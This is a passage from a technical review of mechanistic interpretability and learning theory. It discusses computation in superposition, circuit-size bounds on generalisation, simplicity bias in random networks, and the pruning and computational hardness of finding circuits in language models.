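Newgas estimates that the variance of Hänni and colleagues' sparse construction is proportional to s/(√d · (log m)²). By this estimate, the dense design is better when s grows more slowly than √d/(log m)². But at the sizes in the main experiment, that expression is only about 1.5, less than the three active inputs. The comparison omits constant factors and relies on approximations that Newgas did not prove, so it can't explain the result on its own. Weight decay may have mattered as much, because it penalises many small weights less than a few large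 ones with the same combined effect.

The first layer also gained little from training. When Newgas froze it at random values, the readout followed a similar pattern and the loss was worse only by a constant factor. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a network can learn to read many ANDs from a few neurons, but weaker evidence that it can learn a clever way to compute them.

The dense network also saves only neurons, not parameters. Its readout has 10 million weights, partly because it lists each pair in both orders, while the obvious network has about 15,000 parameters. Saving neurons is useful when later layers need only some of the ANDs or would have needed those weights anyway.

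### A toy model with a misleading target

Other evidence for learned computation in superposition turned out to have a different explanation. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons that appeared to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. Most inputs were 0, and the rest were random numbers between −1 and 1.

Without sharing neurons, the network could compute 50 of the ReLUs exactly and ignore the rest. An ignored output has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 outputs would be 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network had an average error of about 0.06 and handled all 100 inputs about equally well.

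Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, which first appeared as a post in June 2025, traced the advantage to the training target. Braun's network stored the inputs as random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a direct connection carried them past the neurons to the output. Because random directions overlap slightly, a little of every input leaked into the other outputs. The full network had to produce x + ReLU(x), so the neurons also had to cancel this leakage. Their actual target was

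ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M mixes the inputs. If W is the matrix of random directions, M = I − WᵀW.

Bhagat and colleagues found that the extra term made the task easier in a simplified network where they could vary M.

- With M set to zero, training on sparse inputs did no better than computing half of the functions.
- With a random M in place of the original, the network again beat 0.083, and a larger M lowered the loss further, up to a point.
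- A network trained with M went straight back to the loss of the half-and-half solution when training continued without it. This ruled out the idea that M only helps training find a solution that would also work on the clean task.

A likely reason is that ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, so the linear part of the target is x/2 + Mx. M strengthens this part in about half of the 100 directions and weakens it in the others. Fifty neurons can cover the stronger directions, and ignoring the weaker ones then adds less error than it would without M. This fits the paper's finding that the neurons' weights lie mostly in the 50 directions that M strengthens most. Weights derived from M alone also beat 0.083, although they did not match the trained network, which Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain.

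The loss function also affects whether a network learns more functions than it has neurons. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 neurons on the 100 ReLUs without the mixing term M. With squared error, the network again learned only half of the functions. With the mean fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well.

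A simplified case without ReLUs suggests why the exponent matters. Suppose 100 numbers pass through 50 linear channels, and one number is 1 while the others are 0. If the network transmits half of the numbers perfectly and drops the rest, its total error is 0 or 1, with an average of 1/2, whether we square the errors or take their fourth power. A network that treats all the numbers alike can output 1/2 in the right place and spread small errors over the other 99 outputs. Its squared errors also add up to 1/2, with 1/4 from the correct output and 1/4 from the rest, but the fourth powers of its errors add up to only about 0.06. Sharing the channels among all the numbers is therefore much better under the fourth power, but no better under squared error.

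The network trained on fourth powers gives each input a code of five to seven neurons, and the codes overlap. The readout approximately inverts the encoding. This scheme resembles the random groups of Hänni and colleagues, although the task is different. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also built networks that used their own codes and had only three adjustable numbers. The best of these had a loss about 12 per cent higher than the trained network's. This close match is much stronger evidence than a low loss alone, because it tests a specific account of how the neurons jointly compute the outputs.

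For other toy models, the dispute suggests checking that the training target contains only the functions being studied, and measuring the error of each output separately. Braun's network would have passed the second check but not the first. The loss function also matters, since the same 50 neurons either computed the functions jointly or split them up, depending on the exponent in the loss. But squared error does not always prevent sharing. Newgas used root mean squared error, with extra weight on the rare active pairs, and every neuron still contributed to every AND.

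## Whether functions with small circuits generalise well

Newgas could generate as many training examples of the AND task as the networks needed. When examples are limited, a network can fit all of them and still be wrong on new inputs. Is this less likely when a small circuit can compute the task?

In this section, size means the number of gates, or the number of bits for the shortest-description rule. These sizes are upper bounds from theorems. The experiments at the end measure how well a function's table compresses, which is related to circuit size but not the same.

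Counting circuits gives a partial answer. Jacot notes that there are at most (3T²)ᵀ circuits with T nodes, because each node has one of three types and takes at most two inputs from among the T nodes. A circuit that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs gets all N random examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. The product of these two numbers is an upper bound on the chance that any such circuit fits all the examples. For T = 100, N = 100,000 and ε = 0.0104, the bound is below one in a million, so a 100-node circuit that fits every example is almost certainly wrong on at most about 1 per cent of new inputs. With only 1,000 examples, the same calculation does not guarantee that the circuit does better than guessing.

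The generalisation bound for small circuits doesn't apply if training produces a large circuit, even if a small one could perform the task.

### From circuit size to test error

Jacot extends the argument to functions with real-valued outputs. The circuit computes the binary digits of the output from those of the inputs. C(f, ε) is the number of gates in the smallest circuit whose root-mean-square error is at most ε, which is the function's size-error curve N(ε). Suppose this curve grows no faster than ε^(−γ).

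A learner with N examples now has to choose how accurate a circuit to look for. If it allows T gates, the root-mean-square error on new inputs is at most about ε + √(T/N), leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term is the error of the best circuit of that size, and the second is the risk that a worse one fits the examples by chance. Substituting T = ε^(−γ), the terms are equal at ε = N^(−1/(2+γ)). Squaring gives a mean squared error of about

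N^(−2/(2+γ)).

| γ | Exponent of N | Gates to halve the squared error | Examples to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 times as many | 4 times as many |
| 6 | 0.25 | 8 times as many | 16 times as many |
| 18 | 0.1 | 512 times as many | 1,024 times as many |

For a task with an exact circuit of fixed size, such as parity of 20 bits, we can take γ as close to zero as we like, which brings the exponent close to 1.

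We can check Jacot's formula on the collection of parities that Michaud and colleagues studied, where the loss falls as the number of parameters to the power −α. If we measure squared error instead of cross-entropy, each unlearned parity still adds a fixed amount whenever it appears, so the curve has the same shape and γ = 2/α. The formula then gives an exponent of α/(1 + α), the same as the earlier calculation gave for a fixed number of examples per parity.

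Older theory predicts test error from a function's smoothness instead of its circuit size. For functions of d inputs that cannot change faster than a fixed rate, it predicts that squared error falls as the number of examples raised to the power −2/(2 + d). With 100 inputs, halving the squared error would take 2⁵¹ times as many examples. Circuit size can distinguish functions that are equally smooth. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2026) compares the square root with a typical path of Brownian motion, the random jitter of a particle in a fluid. Both are equally smooth by one standard measure, and the classical theory predicts that approximating either to within an error of ε takes about 1/ε² neurons. Converting a circuit for the square root into a network takes only about 1/ε neurons.

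### Why averages stay cheap

Jacot's main result concerns functions that need many gates to approximate, those with γ above 2. Jacot proves that, for any fixed γ above 2, the set of functions with C(f, ε) at most ε^(−γ) for every ε is convex up to a constant. This means that the average of any number of functions in the set needs at most a constant factor more gates than a single member is allowed.

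The average of a million functions can have a surprisingly small circuit, because averaging a random sample of the functions approximates it without a circuit for every one. The average of n randomly chosen functions differs from the full average by about 1/√n, so 1/ε² functions are enough for an error of about ε. If computing each function to accuracy ε takes ε^(−γ) gates, the total is ε^(−γ−2) gates.

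The proof further reduces the computation needed by using multi-level Monte Carlo, a method from numerical simulation. The method writes each function as a rough approximation plus a series of ever smaller corrections, and samples each level separately. Rough approximations vary a lot between functions but take little computation, so the method samples many of them. Fine corrections take a lot of computation but vary little, so a few samples are enough. The table shows the calculation for γ = 4 and ε = 1/16, leaving out constant factors.

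| Accuracy at this level | Gates per function | Functions sampled | Total gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 1/2 | 16 | 512 | 8,192 |
| 1/4 | 256 | 64 | 16,384 |
| 1/8 | 4,096 | 8 | 32,768 |
| 1/16 | 65,536 | 1 | 65,536 |

The total is about 127,000 gates, less than twice the number needed for one function at full accuracy. Plain sampling would take 256 × 65,536 gates, or nearly 17 million. The random choice serves only to prove that a suitable circuit exists. If random samples have a small error on average, at least one particular sample does too, and we use its circuit.

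When γ is above 2, the finest level dominates the total, which is therefore proportional to ε^(−γ). When γ is below 2, the roughest level dominates and the total is about 1/ε², which exceeds the set's limit of ε^(−γ). Jacot therefore calls the range above 2 the *Harder than Monte Carlo* regime.

Convexity can make a minimum much easier to find, because in a convex problem any point that no small step can improve is the best one. Jacot shows that a version of the minimum circuit size problem for real-valued functions is equivalent, up to constants, to finding the best weighted sum of functions built from individual circuits, with a penalty on the total weight. The search could still take more than polynomial time, since there are exponentially many circuits. But if the target is a sum of many small circuits, the time might be exponential only in the size of the largest one.

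### Pruning a residual network

To connect circuits with deep learning, Jacot uses residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running state instead of replacing it. Jacot aims to find a quantity that depends smoothly on the weights and bounds the size of the circuit in the network.

An informal version of the argument removes connections at random.

1. For each parameter θᵢ, let aᵢ be its absolute value times the sensitivity of the output to it. Let R be the sum of all the aᵢ.
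2. Remove most parameters at random and enlarge the survivors, so that each parameter keeps its value on average. If parameter i has an expected number of copies λᵢ, its share of the squared error is about aᵢ²/λᵢ.
3. Choose λᵢ = aᵢR/ε². The squared errors then add up to ε², and at most about R²/ε² parameters survive.

With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, about 10,000 connections are enough, whether the original network had a million parameters or a billion. Like the learning coefficient, R doesn't depend on parameters that have no effect on the output.

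This argument relies on the output changing in proportion to each parameter, which is accurate only for small changes. The rigorous theorem uses a more complicated weighted sum that also limits how strongly errors in one layer can affect the output.

In the opposite direction, Jacot turns circuits into residual networks with a small weighted sum. The values 1 and −1 represent true and false. AND becomes the minimum of two numbers, OR becomes the maximum, and NOT becomes a change of sign. A minimum or maximum passes on one of its inputs unchanged, so a small error doesn't grow through the circuit.

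Translating a circuit into a residual network and back can square its size, so a 1,000-gate circuit might come back with a million gates. Minimising the weighted sum therefore guarantees only that the circuit's size is at most about the square of the smallest possible. This squaring can double γ. If γ = 6, doubling it would lower the exponent for test error from 1/4 to 1/7, and halving the squared error would take 128 times as many examples instead of 16 times.

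Jacot suspects that the loss is usually smaller. For functions composed of smooth pieces, where each piece has d inputs and k derivatives, the guaranteed rate is (d + 3)/k and the best possible rate is d/k. With d = 9 and k = 3, these are 4 and 3. The theorem also leaves out logarithmic factors, limits how rough the target can be, and measures error more strictly in one direction than in the other.

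### What the theorem does not prove

Jacot does not prove that gradient descent minimises the weighted sum. Ordinary training minimises a different quantity, even with weight decay, and the rigorous version of the weighted sum is difficult to differentiate in practice. The informal version is differentiable but has no comparable proof. A theorem about sizes supports the paper's suggestion that training a deep network is almost equivalent to finding the smallest circuit, but the suggestion is still a conjecture.

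In the conclusion, Jacot expects the main difficulty to be showing that training escapes saddle points, where the loss is flat but not at a minimum. Preliminary work suggests that each escape roughly corresponds to learning one more subcircuit. Any theorem about these escapes would have to allow for parity, whose small circuits gradient descent fails to find in a reasonable time. A training time exponential in the size of the largest subcircuit would be compatible with this, but then a small γ wouldn't ensure a low test error after a practical amount of training.

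Jacot also uses the formula to argue that language is far inside the Harder than Monte Carlo regime. The paper takes an exponent of 0.095 for the fall in a language model's test error with more data, from a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues, and gives γ as about 18. Solving 2/(2 + γ) = 0.095 gives γ = 19.05, and a γ of 18 corresponds to an exponent of 0.1. The difference doesn't affect the argument because both values of γ are far above 2.

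The inference has more serious problems. The formula is for squared error, but language models train on cross-entropy, which includes a part that no model can remove because the text itself is unpredictable. Fitting a power law without subtracting that part makes the exponent too small and γ too large. The formula is also an upper bound on the error of a learner that finds small circuits. If test error falls slowly, the task may need large circuits, or training may be missing small ones, and we can't tell which from the exponent alone.

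### Choosing the shortest description

*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2026) avoids the question of rates by assuming that a short program produced the data. The programs work on non-negative whole numbers and true-or-false values. They can add, subtract, compare, multiply by a constant, choose between two values and loop over a block of code. Multiplying two variables requires a loop of additions.

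Each program converts into a ReLU network, with one neuron for each variable and a few layers for each statement. For example, a network can test whether a whole number x is zero by computing

ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x),

which is 1 at zero and 0 at every other whole number. A loop becomes many identical copies of the same layers. The description of a network can replace repeated layers with one copy and a count, so even a huge network can have a short description.

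The learning rule is to pick, from all networks that fit every training example, one with the shortest description. If the program has L statements and V variables, and no variable ever exceeds B, the chance of an error on a new input is at most on the order of

L³V² · ln B / n

for n examples. The proof again counts candidates, since there are only about 2ˢ networks with descriptions of s bits.

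In the main example, the learner sees random numbers between 1 and N, each labelled as prime or not. A short program can test a number by multiplying every pair of smaller numbers and checking whether any product equals it. (The printed program outputs 1 for composite numbers, so its output must be reversed.) The shortest network that fits the data therefore has an error of order (ln N)/n, even though the learner is given no information about divisibility.

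This should be compared with always answering "not prime", which is wrong on only about 5 per cent of numbers up to a billion. About one number in ln N is prime, so the learner needs many more than (ln N)² examples to do better. For N equal to a billion, (ln N)² is only about 430, but the constants are large. The program has roughly ten statements and ten variables, so L³V² is about 100,000. If the remaining constant were 1, the bound would drop below 5 per cent only after more than 40 million examples.

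The prime network also shows that a network with a short description can still be very large. Its program has three nested loops, counting the one for multiplication, and the conversion repeats each loop's layers at least N times. For numbers up to a billion, this gives more than 10²⁷ layers. Jacot points out that choosing the smallest circuit works worse than choosing the shortest program when a program runs for a very long time relative to its length.

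Chatterjee and Sudijono extend the result to data with some wrong labels. If a fraction ρ of the labels is wrong, the shortest network that fits all the labels has an error of order ρ plus a term that shrinks as 1/n. Memorising the wrong labels therefore adds only limited error on other inputs. None of these results gives a practical way to find the shortest network, and the theorems don't cover gradient descent.

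### How often random networks compute simple functions

Experiments can test whether ordinary networks tend to learn simple functions without being explicitly trained to do so. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, used yes-or-no functions of seven bits. Each function gives 128 answers, one for each input, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. To measure a function's complexity K, they wrote its answers as a string in a fixed order and applied a Lempel–Ziv measure, which counts the new patterns a compressor finds as it reads the string.

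They then drew 100 million sets of random weights for a network with ten layers of 40 tanh neurons and recorded which functions the untrained networks computed. Individual simple functions appeared far more often than individual complex ones. With a standard spread of initial weights, the probability of a particular function with complexity K fell roughly as 2^(−K). The number of such functions grows as 2^K, so the two effects nearly cancel. A random network's function was therefore about equally likely to have any level of complexity, whereas a function chosen by tossing coins is almost always complex.

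A slightly weaker bias towards simple functions would make a large difference. If a function's probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), a random network would be about 1,000 times as likely to have complexity 100 as complexity 0. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by making the initial weights more spread out. At eight times the standard spread, they estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that a random network usually computed one.

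Next, they trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until every training answer was right, and tested them on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training half, and picking one at random gives chance-level accuracy on the test half.

| Target function | Standard spread | Eight times the spread | Random choice among functions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Low test error | Much higher test error | Chance |
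| Very complex | Poor | Poor | Chance |

For the targets examined closely, the standard networks usually learned a function simpler than the target, and the networks with more spread learned a more complex one.

In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity limit. With 100 training inputs, test error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. Raising the limit further made the random choice steadily worse, as a counting argument predicts, but hardly affected the standard networks because they were already biased towards simple functions.

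The researchers also predicted the complexity of the functions that training found. They multiplied the probability of each complexity in untrained networks by the chance that a function of that complexity fits the training data. The predictions matched the main trends, so on this task gradient descent behaves much like drawing random networks until one fits the data. Networks trained on small sets of images showed similar patterns under a different complexity measure, but the researchers could not make the same prediction for them because those systems were too large.

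Changing the spread of the weights is a stronger test than observing that networks prefer simple functions, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of simplicity. A large spread also makes tanh networks chaotic, so similar inputs can lead to very different outputs. This sensitivity could partly explain the worse test error.

### How well compression measures simplicity

The ideal measure of complexity would be *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints the table, but no algorithm can compute it in general. Lempel–Ziv measures mainly detect repetition. A short program can print a table that marks the primes with 1s, but a Lempel–Ziv compressor would detect little beyond the rarity of the 1s and the absence of even primes above 2.

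The measured complexity also depends on the order of the inputs. One simple version of the measure cuts a string into pieces, each the shortest that has not appeared before. For parity of seven bits, listing the inputs in ordinary counting order gives 13 pieces. Listing them by their number of 1s gives 7, because the table then consists of eight solid blocks. The order doesn't change the function or its smallest circuit, which has six XOR gates. Mingard and colleagues report that other complexity measures give similar results. This makes it less likely that their overall trend comes from the choice of measure, but the complexity measured for an individual function is still unreliable.

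Complexity also constrains probability less tightly than a formula like 2^(−K) implies. According to *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, the general relationship is an upper bound of the form 2^(−aK−b), where K is an approximate complexity and researchers can fit a and b to a small sample. Under this bound, complex functions must be rare, but simple functions can be rare too. Parity is probably a rare simple function, because flipping any input bit changes its answer, while a random network with the standard spread tends to give similar inputs the same answer.

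## Circuit size at a fixed loss in small language models

Researchers can pick a narrow task within next-word prediction, such as closing a string in code with the right quotation mark, and measure how small a part of a trained network can do it at a given loss. They can't list every answer for next-word prediction as a whole, as Mingard and colleagues could for the functions they studied, which had 128 answers each.

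In this section, a circuit's size is the number of edges (single connections) it contains, unless stated otherwise. The sizes come from searches inside trained networks, and none has been proved to be the smallest possible.

### Pruning to a target loss

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

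They also wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. One is to close a string with the same quotation mark that opened it, single or double. Another is to follow a variable name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string. They pruned the model for each task.

1. Attach a switch to every node. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the model's running state.
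2. When a switch is off, replace the node's activation with its average over the training data.
3. Adjust the switches by an approximate form of gradient descent to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for every node still on.
4. Find the number of nodes at which the loss just reaches the target, normally 0.15.
5. Count the non-zero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

A loss of 0.15 means the model gives the right token a geometric mean probability of about 86 per cent. Guessing evenly between two tokens gives a loss of 0.69.

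Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted Python code equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's, averaged over the tasks. Removing a circuit from the sparse model badly damaged its performance on the task.

Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. At a fixed width, setting more weights to zero made its circuits smaller but its predictions less accurate. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

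Part of the sixteenfold difference may come from counting edges. Pruning removes nodes, so if ten nodes feed another ten in a dense model, all 100 connections count, however little most of them matter. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) counted nodes instead, using small models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

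### The circuit that closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes it in four steps.

1. The model stores single and double opening quotes in separate channels.
2. Two neurons read these channels. One is active for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
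3. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the value of the second to the end of the text.
4. The sign of the copied value determines which closing quote the model predicts.

The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find this circuit without knowing the task in advance. Tracing by hand took about a day for each of the three circuits they studied.

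Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. In an idealised version, two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. The transformers that learned running parity at one length similarly failed at others.

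The researchers describe the bracket circuit as having 7 nodes and 4 edges, but they reached this size partly by hand. They left out redundant parts, including 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, and rescaled two activations to compensate.

### Why the size is only an upper bound

The size of a pruned circuit that reaches the target loss is an upper bound on the size of the smallest such circuit in the network, because the search can miss smaller ones. For each model and task, Gao and colleagues ran 256 pruning jobs with different settings. The first results were generally poor, and even the final circuits often contained nodes that a person could remove. Pruning also keeps the trained weights, so a network with different weights might do the task with fewer edges.

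The bound applies only under the chosen rule for removed nodes. In a task where the model picks "he" or "she" to match a name, Drori needed about 10 nodes when removed nodes were set to zero and roughly 100 when they were set to their average values. A commenter generally found the opposite in their own experiments, so neither rule always gives smaller circuits.

A small circuit may also do something the full model does not. Drori changed the pronoun task so that the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with more than 95 per cent accuracy. One possible reason is that, with many nodes to choose from, pruning can remove a set whose effects happen to cancel in a way that produces these answers. One commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which removed nodes to restore, so that a circuit would pass only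 if it worked whichever nodes were restored.

Transformers also rescale their activations before the final output, which can amplify a faint signal left after pruning. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger at the same loss.

The test inputs also affect which circuits pruning finds. Drori pruned a model on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", each with one male and one female name. In these sentences, a model can predict the pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model must use the first rule, because it also gives the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both names have the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of their circuits followed the second rule and gave the right pronoun almost no probability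 in same-gender sentences.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a circuit ε-faithful if its performance is within a tolerance ε of the full model's, and notes that two circuits with little overlap may both qualify. It also claims that a circuit faithful on a set of prompts is equally faithful on any subset. This is true if ε limits the error on every prompt, but if ε limits only the average error, the average over a tenth of the prompts can be as large as 10ε.

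The choice of target can change which of two models has the smaller circuit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares a standard model with one trained on adversarial inputs. The task is indirect object identification, for example completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

| Share of the full model's performance to keep | Edges, standard model | Edges, adversarially trained model |
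|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | Fewer | More |
| 80 to 85 per cent | Tie | Tie |
| 90 per cent | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95 per cent | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The study tested only widely spaced sizes, so each number is the first tested size that was large enough. It does not count subnetworks below 85 per cent as circuits, because they reproduce the behaviour too poorly.

### How hard it is to find a small circuit

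Better search methods could tighten these bounds, but *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of the search are computationally hard. The paper studies multilayer perceptrons and measures circuit size in neurons. A circuit is *sufficient* if it gives the same output as the whole network after the other neurons are removed. A *local* circuit must do this on given inputs, and a *global* circuit must do it on every possible input.

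| Problem | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit of any size and one neuron it cannot lose | Polynomial time | Open |
| Find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Polynomial time | Open |

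Σ₂ᵖ is a class of problems that contains NP and is probably larger. A computer can quickly check a local circuit by running it, but a global circuit has to match the network on every input, and the number of inputs may be exponential. Limiting the network's depth does not make it easy to find a small sufficient circuit. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of it. These results do not exclude a fast algorithm that always gets within a fixed factor of the minimum, such as two.

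The minimum circuit size problem allows any circuit that computes a given truth table, and nobody knows whether it is NP-hard. Here the circuit must be part of a given network, and the local version of the problem has been proved NP-complete.

The problem in the third row of the table is easier because the circuit doesn't have to be small. Suppose we remove neurons one at a time until none is left. If the empty network gives the wrong output, the output must change from right to wrong at some step. The circuit just before that step is sufficient, but removing the next neuron makes its output wrong. Adolfi and colleagues call this circuit *quasi-minimal*, since many of its other neurons may be unnecessary. They think that a common pruning method, which removes one component at a time if the effect is small, works in practice because it is good at finding quasi-minimal circuits.

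A circuit is *minimal* if no smaller part of it is sufficient. Testing each neuron separately does not show that a circuit is minimal, because removing one neuron can break the output and also removing a second can restore it. Nobody knows whether a fast algorithm can always find a minimal local circuit when the circuit's size is unrestricted.

All these results are for the worst case and require the circuit to match the network's output exactly. A target loss allows approximate outputs, which Adolfi and colleagues leave for future work. Local versions that are NP-complete can also be translated for SAT solvers, programs that often solve large logical problems quickly in practice. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a neural-network verifier to find circuits in vision models, with guarantees that hold over a continuous range of inputs. Its algorithms provably produce circuits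 that meet various definitions of minimality.

### Interpretation at a scale of precision

The target loss affects the interpretation of a network as well as the size of the circuit. In *Dmitry's Koan*, Vaintrob writes: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." His example is an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from how often short sequences of words occur. He says that an n-gram model using sequences of up to three or four words accounts for most of the drop in loss from an untrained network to an 80-billion-parameter Llama language model.

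Choosing evenly among 32,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.4. If an n-gram model had a loss of 4 and a large language model a loss of 2, the n-gram model would achieve 76 per cent of the large model's improvement over choosing evenly. But on a geometric average, it would give the actual next token only about a seventh of the probability that the large model does. The remaining 24 per cent of the improvement would include almost everything that makes a large model useful.

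Explaining all of the loss would be equally unhelpful, because a network also contains noise and memorised examples. Measuring the loss on new data does not exclude all of their effects, as with irregular French verbs. A circuit that stores a quotation shared a few dozen times online can lower the test loss, but few people would want an explanation of the model to include it.

Vaintrob proposes choosing a loss and studying a copy of the model degraded to that loss by tempering. He suggests using the gap between the model's loss and that of a much stronger model as the scale. He reports no experiments with this method and concedes that loss may not be the best measure of precision. Fine-tuning changes loss unpredictably, and some models can lower it just by enlarging their biggest logits.

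A commenter objected that a model's algorithm might change abruptly with scale. An algorithm can have a short description but need so much machinery that it appears only in models above a certain size. In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, may be such a case. An explanation could then fit well near one level of loss and worse on either side of it. N(ε) also allows for abrupt changes, because the smallest program at one tolerance may work quite differently from the smallest at a slightly lower one. Vaintrob agreed that tempering would often disable circuits only partially. He doubts that a network's circuits separate as cleanly as the forces in physics, which matter at very different temperatures from one another.

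### Whether the toy patterns reappear

None of these language-model studies appears to reproduce the corners of the prefix task or the single step of parity. Their circuits grow as the target becomes stricter, but that happens with almost any task, including a random function. Gao and colleagues average their curves over many tasks, which would blur any corners. The true minimum circuit size is also unknown, so the measured sizes can't be compared with it. Vaintrob had expected no visible corners in a large language model.

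Common summaries of the curves could also hide a corner. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that the usual scores average performance over circuit sizes on a linear scale, so going from 1 to 2 per cent of a network counts as much as going from 50 to 51 per cent, where almost any choice of components already works. On that scale, the first 10,101 entries of the prefix task would be too small to see next to the full list of 10¹⁸.

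Circuit sizes in different models are also hard to compare when the error is not fixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits kept 29 to 32 per cent of the edges in a language model with 70 million parameters, but only 2.5 to 3.2 per cent in one with 1.4 billion. However, the larger model's circuits diverged more from the full model's predicted probabilities (0.51 to 0.65, compared with 0.23 to 0.27 for the smaller model). A smaller share of a larger network can also still be more edges.

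Circuits for different tasks can be easier to tell apart when the error is fixed instead of the size. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) tested both methods in Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. It first gave every task a circuit with 2.5 per cent of the edges, then used the smallest circuit for each task that kept 85 per cent of the model's performance. Arithmetic and language circuits were more clearly separated with the second method, probably because the fixed-size circuits for some spelling tasks had included edges that spelling did not need.

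Researchers also haven't settled on a unit for measuring circuit size. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, finds that ordinary neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as features extracted with sparse autoencoders, a common tool for separating overlapping concepts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero ones in sparse models, far more than in dense models. But one weight can belong to many circuits, so adding up the sizes of separate circuits would count it more than once.

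The learning coefficient avoids the choice of unit by measuring the network as a whole. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves a link between this coefficient and the length of a code that describes both the network and its data. In its experiments, networks with larger coefficients tended to be harder to compress. This fits the results on modular addition, where both measures were higher for memorising networks. It also fits Murfet's point that the coefficient is not program length, because a weight that can vary without affecting the loss can be stored with fewer digits, however long the program is.
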